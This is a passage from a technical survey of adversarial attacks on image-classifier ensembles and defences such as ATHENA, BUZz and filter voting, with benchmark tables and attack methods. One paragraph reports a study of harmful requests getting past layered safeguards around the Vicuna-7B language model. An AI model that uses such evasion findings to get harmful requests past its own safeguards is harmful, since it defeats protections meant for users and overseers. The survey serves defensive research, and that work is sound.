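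This attack is closer to what the defence needs to withstand, but its random transformations may weaken it. ATHENA's averaging rule uses a fixed set of filters, so an attacker could add up the gradients of all the branches without sampling. Instead, this attacker searches for an image that still fools the model after shifts of up to a quarter of its width, even though the ensemble never applies such shifts. Meng and colleagues also argue that many of their filters hinder attackers because they aren't differentiable, but BPDA was designed for such filters and replaces them with a smooth function when computing gradients. A more demanding test would run PGD on the averaged output of all 22 branches, with many random starts and BPDA where necessary.

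Later attacks on similar ensembles suggest that ATHENA's accuracy would probably drop sharply under such a test. EOT removed most of the accuracy of Koziak and Guo's system of filtered copies, and in some tests it did the same to Jang and colleagues' system of 64 views. Both systems run a single network on all the copies, whereas ATHENA trains a separate network for each filter. Separate training may make it harder to find one perturbation that works against every network, though He and colleagues found one for every picture they attacked, using eleven separately trained specialists as simultaneous targets.

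### What a test of "unknown" attacks requires

Meng and colleagues used nine attacks on MNIST, all of which search for small changes to pixel values under various norms. This tests whether ATHENA depends on a particular search method, but it is weaker evidence of how ATHENA handles unfamiliar types of perturbation, such as warping or fog. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that changes within a norm limit can't represent many realistic variations in images.

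The benchmark of unforeseen attacks by Kang and colleagues, which they revised in 2023, is closer to a fair test. It contains nineteen attacks outside the usual norm limits, which all work in the same way:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A is a differentiable program that draws an effect on the picture, and δ contains the effect's settings. The attacker runs PGD on δ instead of the pixels. In the "wood" attack, for instance, A lays rings like wood grain over the picture and δ controls their shape. Eight core attacks determine the score: wood grain, snow, JPEG artefacts, elastic warping, pixelation, coloured glitches, a kaleidoscope of polygons, and a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise. Designers may use the other eleven for tuning.

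The rules restrict both sides. The attacker has full access to the model, and the defence must allow gradients to be computed, which excludes gradient masking. The defender may not train on any of the eight core attacks. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight. Kang and colleagues report these results for ImageNet:

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
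| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L∞, 8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L2) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training (L∞, 4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to the L∞ attack but did better on the unforeseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, had the highest score. L∞ accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how these models ranked on unforeseen attacks.

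Variety within a single model's training also helps. In the 2019 version of the benchmark, which used a different score, Kang and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 with AugMix raised its score from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training or extra branches. In the later version, combining L∞ adversarial training with PixMix, another image-blending method, raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1%. An ensemble of 22 networks should outperform such single models to justify its extra computation.

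UA2 is limited because it averages over attacks. DINOv2's accuracy ranged from 46.2% against the kaleidoscope to 14.2% against snow, so an attacker who chose the worst of the eight for each picture could reduce accuracy to 14.2% or less. A demanding test of a filter ensemble would withhold some types of perturbation from the design process, optimise each one against the whole system, including its voting rule, and count a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. It would also let the attacker combine types.

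### Training one model for several types

A defender can also train one model on several types of perturbation instead of using a different filter for each. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this in 2019. Both apply every type of perturbation to a training picture at each step. The "max" strategy then trains the model on the most damaging result, while the "avg" strategy trains it on all the results.

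On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's specialists reached 71.0% accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 4 steps and 66.2% against L1 changes, which limit the sum of all the changes. When an attacker could choose either type for each picture, the L∞ specialist kept 16.4% and the "max" model kept 61.1%. A single model that matched both specialists, with its failures overlapping on as many pictures as possible, would have kept 66.2%, so covering both types lowered accuracy by about 5 points. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that these accuracies might fall if the attacks started from several random points, although Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 restarts for its gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

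The "max" model's average accuracy over the two types was 64.1%, only 3 points higher than when the attacker could choose the type for each picture. Most pictures were therefore either safe from both types or vulnerable to both. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's account of inputs that are hard for every program, and suggests that some pictures will remain difficult however a designer divides the work.

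Training against L∞ changes together with rotations and shifts gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either type. When the attacker could combine the two, using part of each allowance, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, letting the attacker combine them lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining L∞ and L1 changes reduced accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh also describe a simple selector for this case. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a system could send pictures with such areas to the rotation specialist and all others to the L∞ specialist. This would achieve the best possible average over the two types, which their jointly trained model did not. But it wouldn't necessarily withstand an attacker who chooses the type, and an attacker who combined a rotation with L∞ noise would get the picture sent to the rotation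 specialist, whose accuracy under the L∞ attack was 0%.

Their worst result came from MNIST. A model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together seemed robust to all three, but its accuracy was only about 50% when they also used attacks that don't rely on gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold, which stops small L∞ changes to black pixels. L1 and L2 attacks can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient-based search can't detect that doing so would help. Adversarial training can therefore cause gradient masking in a single model, even without an input filter.

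It is less clear whether training on several known types of attack helps against unknown ones. In the 2019 benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of training on L2 alone but raised the score only from 50.7 to 50.9. In the 2023 version, a method that learns which noise to train on reached 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Kang and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best model trained on a single norm. However, another of their tables lists 45.8% for an L2-trained network of the same design, which would make the gain closer to 5 points.

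Recent work still finds conflicts between attack types. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks and briefly trained it on other attacks, one at a time, measuring its accuracy against all of them before and after. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most other attacks, such as fog and warping, but training against most of those reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks. Training against pixelation even reduced robustness to pixelation.

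Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to parameter drift, in which many training steps against one attack move the network's weights out of the region that resisted the others. Their method therefore switches attacks often. It treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play while still learning what each one pays. An attack gets a higher score if training on it has recently reduced the model's loss, both on that attack and on the others, and rarely used attacks get a bonus. Each step requires only one attack, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of attacks, as it does with Tramèr and Boneh's strategies. Wang and colleagues report better overall robustness than earlier methods across 21 attacks. But they include all 21 in the training, so the result doesn't show how well the method resists unforeseen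 perturbations.

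## Choosing filters whose sensitivities are weakly correlated

Training a network for each of several dozen filters takes a lot of computation, so a designer may prefer to pick two or three filters that work well together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Defense with Data Diversity*, propose choosing the filters whose sensitivities to perturbations are least correlated. Littlewood and Miller's covariance concerned failures, whereas sensitivity is only how much a filter's output changes when its input is perturbed, so a designer can measure it before training any networks.

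### From sensitivities to a rule

Li and colleagues use a majority vote among three branches, each with its own trained network. If all three branches classify the clean picture correctly, an attacker has to fool at least two of them with the same perturbation.

The sensitivity of a filter g to a perturbation δ of a picture x is

r = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

in the L2 norm, or in other words the size of the perturbation that reaches the network. The network is certain to keep its answer if r stays below a safe radius

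R = m / (√2 · L)

where m is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the list of scores can move for each unit of change in the input. The factor √2 allows for the two leading scores moving in opposite directions.

A perturbation can fool both branches only if each branch's sensitivity r is at least its safe radius R, which implies r₁r₂ ≥ R₁R₂. So if the product of the sensitivities is below the product of the safe radii, the perturbation cannot fool both branches. If both radii are 0.5, their product is 0.25. Sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.3 multiply to 0.24, so the perturbation may fool the first branch but not the second. A pair of branches can fail this test even when one of them is safe. Sensitivities of 2.0 and 0.3 multiply to 0.6, which is above 0.25, but the second branch is still safe because 0.3 is below its radius of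 0.5.

Correlation comes in through the average of the product. If both sensitivities have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

E[r₁r₂] = μ² + ρσ²

Lower correlation reduces the average product, which makes the safe condition easier to meet. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, reducing ρ from 0.90 to 0.02 lowers the average by 18%, from 1.225 to 1.005. With σ = 0.05, the same change lowers it by only 0.2%. Pixel noise of a fixed strength tends to give a small σ because the contributions of thousands of colour values average out. Correlation may therefore matter less than the rule suggests.

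### Four ways the argument can fail

The formula requires the two sensitivities to have the same distribution, which is how Li and colleagues define filters of "high quality". Ordinary filters can have very different distributions. For example, moving each colour value in the 32-pixel horse picture up or down by 8 steps at random makes a change with an L2 size of 1.74. A filter that replaces each block of 4×4 pixels with its average reduces this to about 0.43. Rounding to eight levels per colour increases it to about 3.7, because some values jump across rounding boundaries. The average product of two sensitivities near 0.43 is about 0.2 even if they are perfectly correlated, while the average product of two near 3.7 is about 14 even if they are uncorrelated.

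A small product isn't enough to choose filters by either, because the safe radii also differ. A filter that halves every colour value halves its own sensitivity, but the network behind it must then respond twice as strongly to tell the same pictures apart, which halves the network's safe radius.

Li and colleagues use noise to measure the correlation between filters' sensitivities, but an attacker can choose perturbations that noise almost never produces. Block averaging removes three quarters of the random change to the horse image because increases and decreases within a block mostly cancel. If the attacker changes all 16 pixels in each block in the same direction, averaging leaves the full change of 1.74. Rounding still enlarges this change to about 3.7, so both filters respond strongly to it, no matter how weakly their responses to noise were correlated.

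Sensitivity also doesn't account for the direction of a change. Suppose a filtered picture has only two numbers, and the network's answer changes when the first rises by 1 but doesn't depend on the second. Two such branches can both keep their answers with sensitivities of 3, if only the second number rises, or both fail with sensitivities of 1, if only the first does. Li and colleagues mention the angle between the changes as an alternative measure, but leave it out because the harmful direction depends on the network as well as the filter.

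Finally, the rule concerns an average, so individual perturbations can exceed the limit. Suppose the product of the safe radii is again 0.25, and r₁r₂ is 0.1 for 999 perturbations in a thousand and 1.0 for the last one. The average is 0.1009, well below 0.25, but an attacker needs only that last perturbation, as with the tiny overlap between two branches' failures discussed earlier.

### Three ensembles on CIFAR-10

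Li and colleagues added noise of up to 20 brightness steps to 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures and measured the correlations between the sensitivities of several filters. The high-pass filter had a correlation of 0.90 with the unfiltered picture, probably because most of the energy in pixel noise lies at the frequencies this filter keeps. The correlation for greyscale was 0.47. The lowest correlation, 0.02, was between a low-pass filter and a filter that reduces each picture to 16 colours.

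They built one ensemble from the unfiltered, low-pass and 16-colour branches, and another from the unfiltered, high-pass and greyscale branches. A third consisted of three networks trained with Gaussian noise. The attack on each was a 20-step version of BPDA that followed the sum of the branches' gradients. With averaged scores, the low-correlation ensemble had these leads in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

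| L∞ limit | Lead over high-correlation ensemble | Lead over noise-trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 25.54 | 27.52 |
| 10/255 | 15.46 | 22.40 |
| 15/255 | 9.53 | 14.33 |
| 20/255 | 5.59 | 8.59 |

The low-correlation ensemble always performed best, but its lead over the high-correlation one shrank by almost four fifths as the limit rose. This is expected from the inequality, because a larger perturbation raises the sensitivities but leaves the safe radii unchanged, so more perturbations can fool two branches at once.

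It is less clear that correlation caused the lead. Li and colleagues also tested each branch separately on adversarial examples made for the unfiltered network. The 16-colour, low-pass and downsized branches kept more than 60% accuracy against PGD at 20/255. The greyscale and high-pass branches did worse than the unfiltered network against FGSM at 10/255 and above. So the high-correlation ensemble also had weaker branches, at least against transferred attacks, and might have done worse for that reason alone.

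Confusing diversity with member strength can reverse a result. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examines groups of three language models that vote on exam questions, with no attacker. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and the gain from voting was −0.69. Adjusting for each group's best and average accuracy changed it to +0.29. A fair test of the minimum-correlation rule would likewise compare ensembles whose branches are equally robust on their own.

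The attack may also have been too weak, since 20 steps of BPDA is not a demanding test. When Li and colleagues attacked the low-correlation ensemble, the accuracy of its low-pass branch stopped falling beyond 5/255, even though a looser limit can only help an attacker. At 10/255, the ensemble beat an adversarially trained network by 12.53 points without any adversarial training. This would be remarkable if it held against stronger attacks, but Li and colleagues don't report testing any. They also combined the two defences and reached 71.53% accuracy with a majority vote at 5/255.

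### Filters that an attacker can undo

The rule is better for identifying filters that add almost nothing. Flipping a picture or rotating it by 90 degrees moves the perturbation without changing its size, so the sensitivity is the same as with no filter, and the correlation between the two is 1.

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), Liao, Fang and colleagues tested such filters in ensembles like those of Meng and colleagues. They separated reversible filters (flips, shifts and quarter turns) from irreversible ones such as compression and blurring. When the branches used reversible filters, PGD examples made for one branch fooled the others 59.71% of the time on average.

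Liao and colleagues' simplest attack ranks the branches by how well their adversarial examples transfer, attacks the top one, and then reverses its filter to get an ordinary image. Attacking a single branch this way with PGD lowered the whole reversible ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Ensembles with irreversible filters kept about 50%, and adding more branches made little difference. They conclude that the limited robustness came mainly from the irreversible filters rather than the number of models. But they attacked the irreversible ensembles only with transferred examples, so the 50% figure probably overstates those ensembles' robustness.

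### Gradient alignment

Other researchers measure diversity by comparing the networks' gradients, which takes in the directions that Li and colleagues left out. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), Kariyappa and Qureshi add a penalty during training when the members' gradients line up. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two loss gradients g₁ and g₂:

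cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

If an attacker takes a small step of L2 length ε along g₁, the second model's loss rises by about ε‖g₂‖ cos(g₁, g₂). At a cosine of 0.9, this increase is about 90% of what a step of the same length along g₂ would cause, and at a cosine of 0 it is close to zero.

This is a good reason to expect less transfer, but it offers limited protection from an attacker who knows both models. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the attacker can step in the direction halfway between them. To first order, each loss then rises by 1/√2, or 71%, of the most it could rise for a step of that length. A step 1.41 times as long raises both losses by the full amount.

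Gradients can also change direction within a short distance. *TRS* (2021) takes this into account with a bound on the probability that an attack aimed at a particular wrong label transfers from one model to the other:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean pictures, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives for the attacker's label, and B is the largest gradient size. S is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any picture, and β limits how fast the gradients can change. The bound holds only when the limit ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. Lowering S from 1 to 0 by making the gradients perpendicular reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. Unless β is small, the bound gives little or no guarantee.

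The experiments in the same paper support this. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% robust accuracy against 50 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Adding a penalty for large gradients near each training picture raised this to 50.5%. Against one-step FGSM with a limit of 0.02, the ensemble without the penalty had scored higher, with 56.1% compared with 44.2% for the ensemble with it.

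*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2024) found that smoother models, with lower Lipschitz constants, are individually more robust, but attacks transfer more easily between them in an ensemble. In Li and colleagues' terms, lowering the Lipschitz constant enlarges the safe radii but makes joint failures more likely. This is compatible with the theory in *TRS*, where smoothness ties transfer more closely to gradient similarity, so attacks should transfer well between smooth models with similar gradients.

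### Transfer between members

The most direct measure of correlated sensitivity is how often attacks transfer from one member to another, which He and colleagues measured for three detectors. DVERGE, a 2020 method, uses transfer by training each member on adversarial examples made for the others.

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) re-tested DVERGE and three other kinds of ensemble. One was ADP, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which encourages members to disagree about the incorrect classes. Yu and colleagues noticed that when members have very different gradients, the sum of those gradients can be small or misleading, so training for diversity can cause gradient masking. Their attack gives each member a weight that depends on how much a change in its answer would change the ensemble's answer, and it adjusts the weights at every step.

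These are the results for ensembles of five networks that average their probabilities, on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps:

| Ensemble | What the training makes diverse | Accuracy in earlier or reproduced tests | Accuracy under Yu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of wrong classes | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's | Gradients | 41.4% | 16.1% |
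| TRS | Gradients, with smoothness | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| DVERGE | Vulnerability to each other's attacks | 55.7% | 39.5% |

The TRS figures come from networks that Yu and colleagues trained with the published code. These networks were much weaker than the originals even under ordinary PGD, so the attack explains only part of the fall from 50.5%. At a limit of 0.02, most of the ensembles had robust accuracy at or near 0%.

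DVERGE also came first with three and with eight members, which suggests that transfer is a better measure than gradient alignment. But DVERGE is close to adversarial training, so its members may simply be stronger, and Li and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. When Yu and colleagues tested versions that included adversarial training, at a limit of 0.03, accuracy fell from 42.7% with three members to 39.4% with eight.

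*TREND* (2020) also reports that ensembles were more robust when attacks transferred poorly between their members, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) still uses transfer between members to compare defences. The case for gradient cosines has weakened because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out, robust models have gradients near zero at many pixels, while the cosine treats every pixel as active.

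Transfer rates depend on how the tester scales the perturbations, though. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system with a few conventional networks. When the perturbations were scaled to what each attacked model could withstand, they transferred less often between fly models (15%) than between conventional networks of the same size (29%). At a fixed limit, they transferred more often between fly models (61%) than between conventional networks (50%). The fly models had more similar gradients under both scalings. Each condition included only six ordered pairs of conventional networks, which is too few to rank the two families.

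### Measuring the members or the whole system

All these measures describe members, but an attacker faces the whole system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured the difference for safeguards around a language model, where a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past every safeguard. The paper distinguishes three quantities that researchers often treat as one: whether the same requests can succeed when an attacker targets each safeguard separately, whether two safeguards fail on the same wording, and how often an attack on the whole system succeeds.

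Their main tests used Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. In separate attacks on six safeguards, 47% of the requests got past every one, so a designer might expect the combined system to fail 47% of the time. Attacks on the combined system succeeded 57% of the time. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so combining all six lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points expected from the separate tests. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

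They also ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, and successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above this. Much of the apparent overlap arose because answers to some requests were easier to elicit than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of inputs that are hard for every program. A designer who compares filters by their joint failures therefore needs a similar baseline from repeated attacks on the unfiltered model.

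## BUZz: secret transformations and a unanimous vote

A designer who expects attackers to study the defence can keep part of it secret. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system, called BUZz. It uses two, four or eight networks, each with its own secret filter, and returns a label only if all the networks agree on it. Otherwise it flags the picture as adversarial.

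Each filter has two steps. The first is a linear transformation of the picture x, treated as a list of numbers:

c(x) = Ax + b

The matrix A mixes the pixel values, and b adds a fixed pattern. The second step enlarges the result. Mahmood and colleagues draw A and b at random once for each network, then train the network on pictures passed through its filter.

On CIFAR-10, a fully random A cost too much clean accuracy, so they set A to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The remaining filter shifts 35% of the pixels by random amounts, up to half the brightness range, and enlarges the picture to anything from 32 pixels a side (no change) to 104. Unlike most of the filters discussed so far, this one doesn't remove any of the perturbation. If i is the enlargement and η the perturbation, then

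i(x + η + b) = i(x + b) + i(η)

so each network receives the whole perturbation, only enlarged. Any protection on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from differences in what the networks have learned and from the system's option to abstain.

### A zone of abstention between classes

Suppose an attacker gradually changes a picture of a horse in a direction that makes two networks more likely to label it a dog. One network switches to "dog" when the change reaches an L2 size of 0.5, and the other switches at 0.8. A system that requires both labels to match abstains between 0.5 and 0.8, so the attacker has to reach 0.8. If the second network switches to "cat" instead, the system keeps abstaining until both networks give the same wrong label.

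Mahmood and colleagues call this region a buffer zone. Adding a network never shrinks the zone, because every picture that already caused disagreement still does. The researchers illustrate the zones with two-dimensional slices through the space around one test picture. One axis follows the networks' average gradient, and the other is a random direction. But an attacker can search all 3,072 dimensions for a direction in which the zone is narrow.

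### What the attacker knows

The attacker in this threat model has all 50,000 training pictures and can query BUZz with any number of others. BUZz returns a label or an abstention, never probabilities. The attacker also knows how the designer sampled the filters, but not the sampled values or the networks' weights. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and only the key is secret.

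With this access, the attacker trains an imitation:

1. Ask BUZz to label the training pictures, and train a small network on the answers.
2. Alter each picture slightly, using the small network's gradients, and ask BUZz to label the new pictures too.
3. Retrain on the enlarged set, and repeat for four rounds.
4. Make adversarial examples against the small network and submit them to BUZz.

Mahmood and colleagues tried six methods for the last step. The momentum iterative method (MIM) was usually the most successful. It is a version of the iterated fast gradient sign method in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps.

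### The price of abstention

An attack success rate alone would make a system that always abstains look perfect. Mahmood and colleagues therefore combine it with the loss of clean accuracy. Let p be the clean accuracy of an undefended network, γ the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence, and α the share of correctly classified pictures on which an attack then succeeds. The defended system gets a share p − γ of the clean pictures right. If someone attacks every picture, it still deals properly with (p − γ)(1 − α) of them, by giving the right label or flagging the attack. The total loss, compared with an undefended network that nobody attacks, is

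δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α

On CIFAR-10, p is 0.93. For two networks, δ is 0.07 + 0.86 × 0.32, or 0.35. The table gives this and other results against the strongest attack that did not aim for a particular label. Some values of δ differ from the published ones by 0.01 because of rounding.

| System | γ | α | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BUZz, two networks | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
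| BUZz, four networks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| BUZz, eight networks | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| One network with a filter, never abstains | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Two networks of different designs, no filters | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| One ordinary network, abstains below 95% confidence | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| One ordinary network, abstains below 99% confidence | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Increasing the number of networks from four to eight cuts the attacker's success rate in half but hardly changes δ, because the system also loses another 5 points of clean accuracy. BUZz barely improves δ against attackers who need one particular wrong label. Such attacks transfer poorly even to an ordinary network. Its δ is 0.18, and the three versions of BUZz have values from 0.16 to 0.19.

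The measure assumes that every picture is under attack. If only a share q is attacked, the loss is γ + q(p − γ)α. By this formula, eight networks do better than one undefended network only if attackers alter more than about 28% of the pictures, and two networks do better only above about 18%. These thresholds treat an abstention and a wrong label as equally bad. In a system where a wrong label is much worse, BUZz would be worth using at lower rates of attack.

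An attacker may also want the system to abstain. A car that can't classify a stop sign has a problem even if no network mislabels it, and an attacker can overwhelm a moderation service that sends every flagged picture to a person. Mahmood and colleagues count a flagged attack as a success for the defence, so α doesn't include this kind of harm. To cause an abstention, the attacker only needs to change the answer of one network out of eight, whichever is easiest to fool. Adding networks therefore makes it harder to cause wrong labels but easier to cause abstentions.

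### Different filters or just caution?

The last two rows of the table come from a control without filters or voting, in which a single ordinary network abstains unless its confidence reaches a threshold. When attack success rate is plotted against loss of clean accuracy, the network with a 99% threshold falls almost exactly on the straight line between BUZz with four networks and BUZz with eight. With a 95% threshold, it loses as much clean accuracy as BUZz with two networks, but fewer attacks succeed, 23% compared with 32%. So on CIFAR-10, a single network that abstains on low-confidence pictures matches the benefit of BUZz against these attacks.

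The filters do seem to help. Attacks succeeded 37% of the time against two unfiltered networks of different designs, 5 points more than against two BUZz networks with the same loss of clean accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because one of the unfiltered networks also had a different architecture. As with ATHENA, identical unfiltered networks trained from different starting weights would be a better control, but Mahmood and colleagues don't report results for them.

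The results are more favourable to BUZz on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The filters there use random matrices as well as random patterns, so they do change the perturbation. At the same clean accuracy of 85%, the best attack succeeded on 50% of the pictures against one network with a 99% threshold and on 33% against two BUZz networks.

A confidence threshold is also easier to attack than a unanimous vote. Mahmood and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the imitation to find examples that it misclassifies with high confidence, much as Sharma and Chen did against feature squeezing. None of the attacks in the table were adapted to the threshold this way. But they weren't adapted to BUZz's filters either, since the imitation was always a single network without filters.

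### A re-test with weaker and stronger attackers

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences, including BUZz, against attackers with different amounts of training data. Three of its authors had also worked on BUZz, and the attacks use the same settings, so the test is wider but not independent. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against MIM, counting flagged attacks as correct. The attacker in the first row trains the imitation on the original labels and makes no queries.

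| What the attacker has | One ordinary network | BUZz, two networks | BUZz, eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pictures, no queries | 38.4% | 69.9% | 89.2% |
| Queries and 1% of the pictures | 79.3% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Queries and 25% | 59.7% | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| Queries and 50% | 42.6% | 74.2% | 94.7% |
| Queries and 75% | 39.2% | 73.6% | 94.2% |
| Queries and all the pictures | 25.9% | 75.2% | 92.6% |

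Against the strongest attacker, BUZz with eight networks improved accuracy by 66.7 points, while seven of the nine defences improved it by less than 25. These figures cover only pictures that the system classified correctly before the attack. After accounting for the 17 points of clean accuracy lost with eight networks, BUZz handled about 70% of all pictures correctly under attack, compared with 24% for the ordinary network.

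The only other defence to gain more than 25 points on CIFAR-10 was *The Odds are Odd*, which gained 31.9. It adds noise to a picture and flags the picture if the network's outputs change suspiciously. ADP, one of the ensembles that Yu and colleagues attacked, never abstains and did worse than the ordinary network. These results are further evidence that abstention matters more than the number of networks.

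When the attacker had all the training pictures, queries lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 38.4% to 25.9% but made the attack on BUZz slightly weaker, probably because the attacker discarded every picture on which BUZz abstained. The imitation had no class for abstentions, so it couldn't learn where the buffer zones were. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether an attacker would gain by using these pictures. An attacker could use them by giving the imitation an "adversarial" class, as He and colleagues did when attacking detectors. Until someone tries this on BUZz, 92.6% is better read as its accuracy against one particular imitation than against the best attacker without access to its internals.

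The re-test also left out attacks that use only queries, partly because a little randomness is enough to disrupt them. BUZz isn't random, so it doesn't have that protection. A later version of the work, *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), renamed the system "barrier zones" and included three query-only attacks, among them HopSkipJump. It reported more than 85% robust accuracy against all 14 attacks tried, while the query-only attacks always succeeded against an undefended network.

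### If the secret leaks

In their 2019 paper, Mahmood and colleagues introduce secret transformations to reduce transfer between the networks, but they also argue that BUZz would remain secure without the secrecy. A perturbation would still have to fool every network at once, which they expect to remain difficult. They did not test an attacker who knew the filters.

An attacker who learned the filters but not the weights could train eight networks with the same filters on the public training pictures, then search for a perturbation that fools them all. An attacker who also had the weights could attack the real networks directly. Adding a pattern and enlarging a picture are both differentiable, so the attacker could compute gradients through the filters for the summed loss of all eight networks. The same approach defeated the eleven specialists that He and colleagues attacked, and there is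 no obvious reason BUZz would do better. Replacing a leaked filter would also require retraining the network that uses it.

The attacker may not need the real filters. They could draw new ones with the same public method, train networks on them and hope that adversarial examples made against those networks also fool BUZz. Mahmood and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a network for every possible filter, but leave for future work whether a small representative sample would be enough. When they redrew the filters five times, attack success changed by only about a percentage point. This makes BUZz's performance predictable, but we would also expect it if networks with different secret filters had similar weaknesses.

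Attackers can identify some filters by querying the model. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studied ordinary filters such as cropping, shrinking and compression. An unknown filter made query-only attacks up to seven times less effective, because the attacker wasted queries on changes that the filter removed. However, a few hundred queries were often enough to identify the filter, after which the attacks worked as well as they did without it. BUZz's filters are harder to identify, since each pattern contains hundreds of random numbers. But its CIFAR-10 filters don't remove any changes, so an attacker who hasn't identified them doesn't waste queries in this way.

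Assuming unlimited queries is also generous to the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) argues that flagged queries hurt an attacker more than other queries because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account, and finds that existing query-only attacks make many flagged queries. A service that uses BUZz could count each user's abstentions, which would hinder an attacker who has to search along the edge of a buffer zone.

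### Later work on secret filters

Later designs use keys more literally. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) divides each picture into small blocks and shuffles the pixels within each block in an order set by a secret key. Each network learns from pictures shuffled with its own key. The paper cites earlier work finding that different keys reduce transfer even between networks with the same architecture. Shuffling is also a linear transformation, so it provides a matrix A that changes colour pictures without scrambling their overall layout. But anyone with the key can undo the shuffling exactly, as with the reversible filters that Liao and colleagues attacked.

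If the filters leaked, attackers might also have more control than Mahmood and colleagues allow for. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that a single perturbation can cause different errors, each chosen by the attacker, depending on how the image is transformed. If this also works across separately trained networks, an attacker who knew the filters could either make the networks all agree on a wrong label or make them disagree so that the system abstains.

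*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) later tested secret preprocessing on Magika, a file classifier in commercial use that reads only certain stretches of bytes from each file. The defender secretly changes which stretches the model reads, while the attacker prepares adversarial files using the released version. This mismatch made transfer much less successful, but nearly all attacks succeeded once the attacker used perturbations larger than those used in training.

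## Barrage of Random Transforms: filters drawn at random

BUZz chooses its filters once and keeps them secret. A designer can instead publish the whole method and draw new filters for every picture, so that even a well-informed attacker knows only how likely each filter is. In 2017, Guo and colleagues recommended this randomness because a perturbation then has to work for many possible filtered pictures instead of one. They also recommended filters that are hard to differentiate.

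### Three filters and a re-test

Two of their filters met both conditions. Total-variation minimisation rebuilds a picture from a random half of its pixels, and quilting rebuilds it from small patches of clean photographs. For each patch of the input, quilting finds the ten most similar patches in a library of a million and picks one at random. None of the attacker's pixels reach the network, so the attacker can only influence which patches the filter picks.

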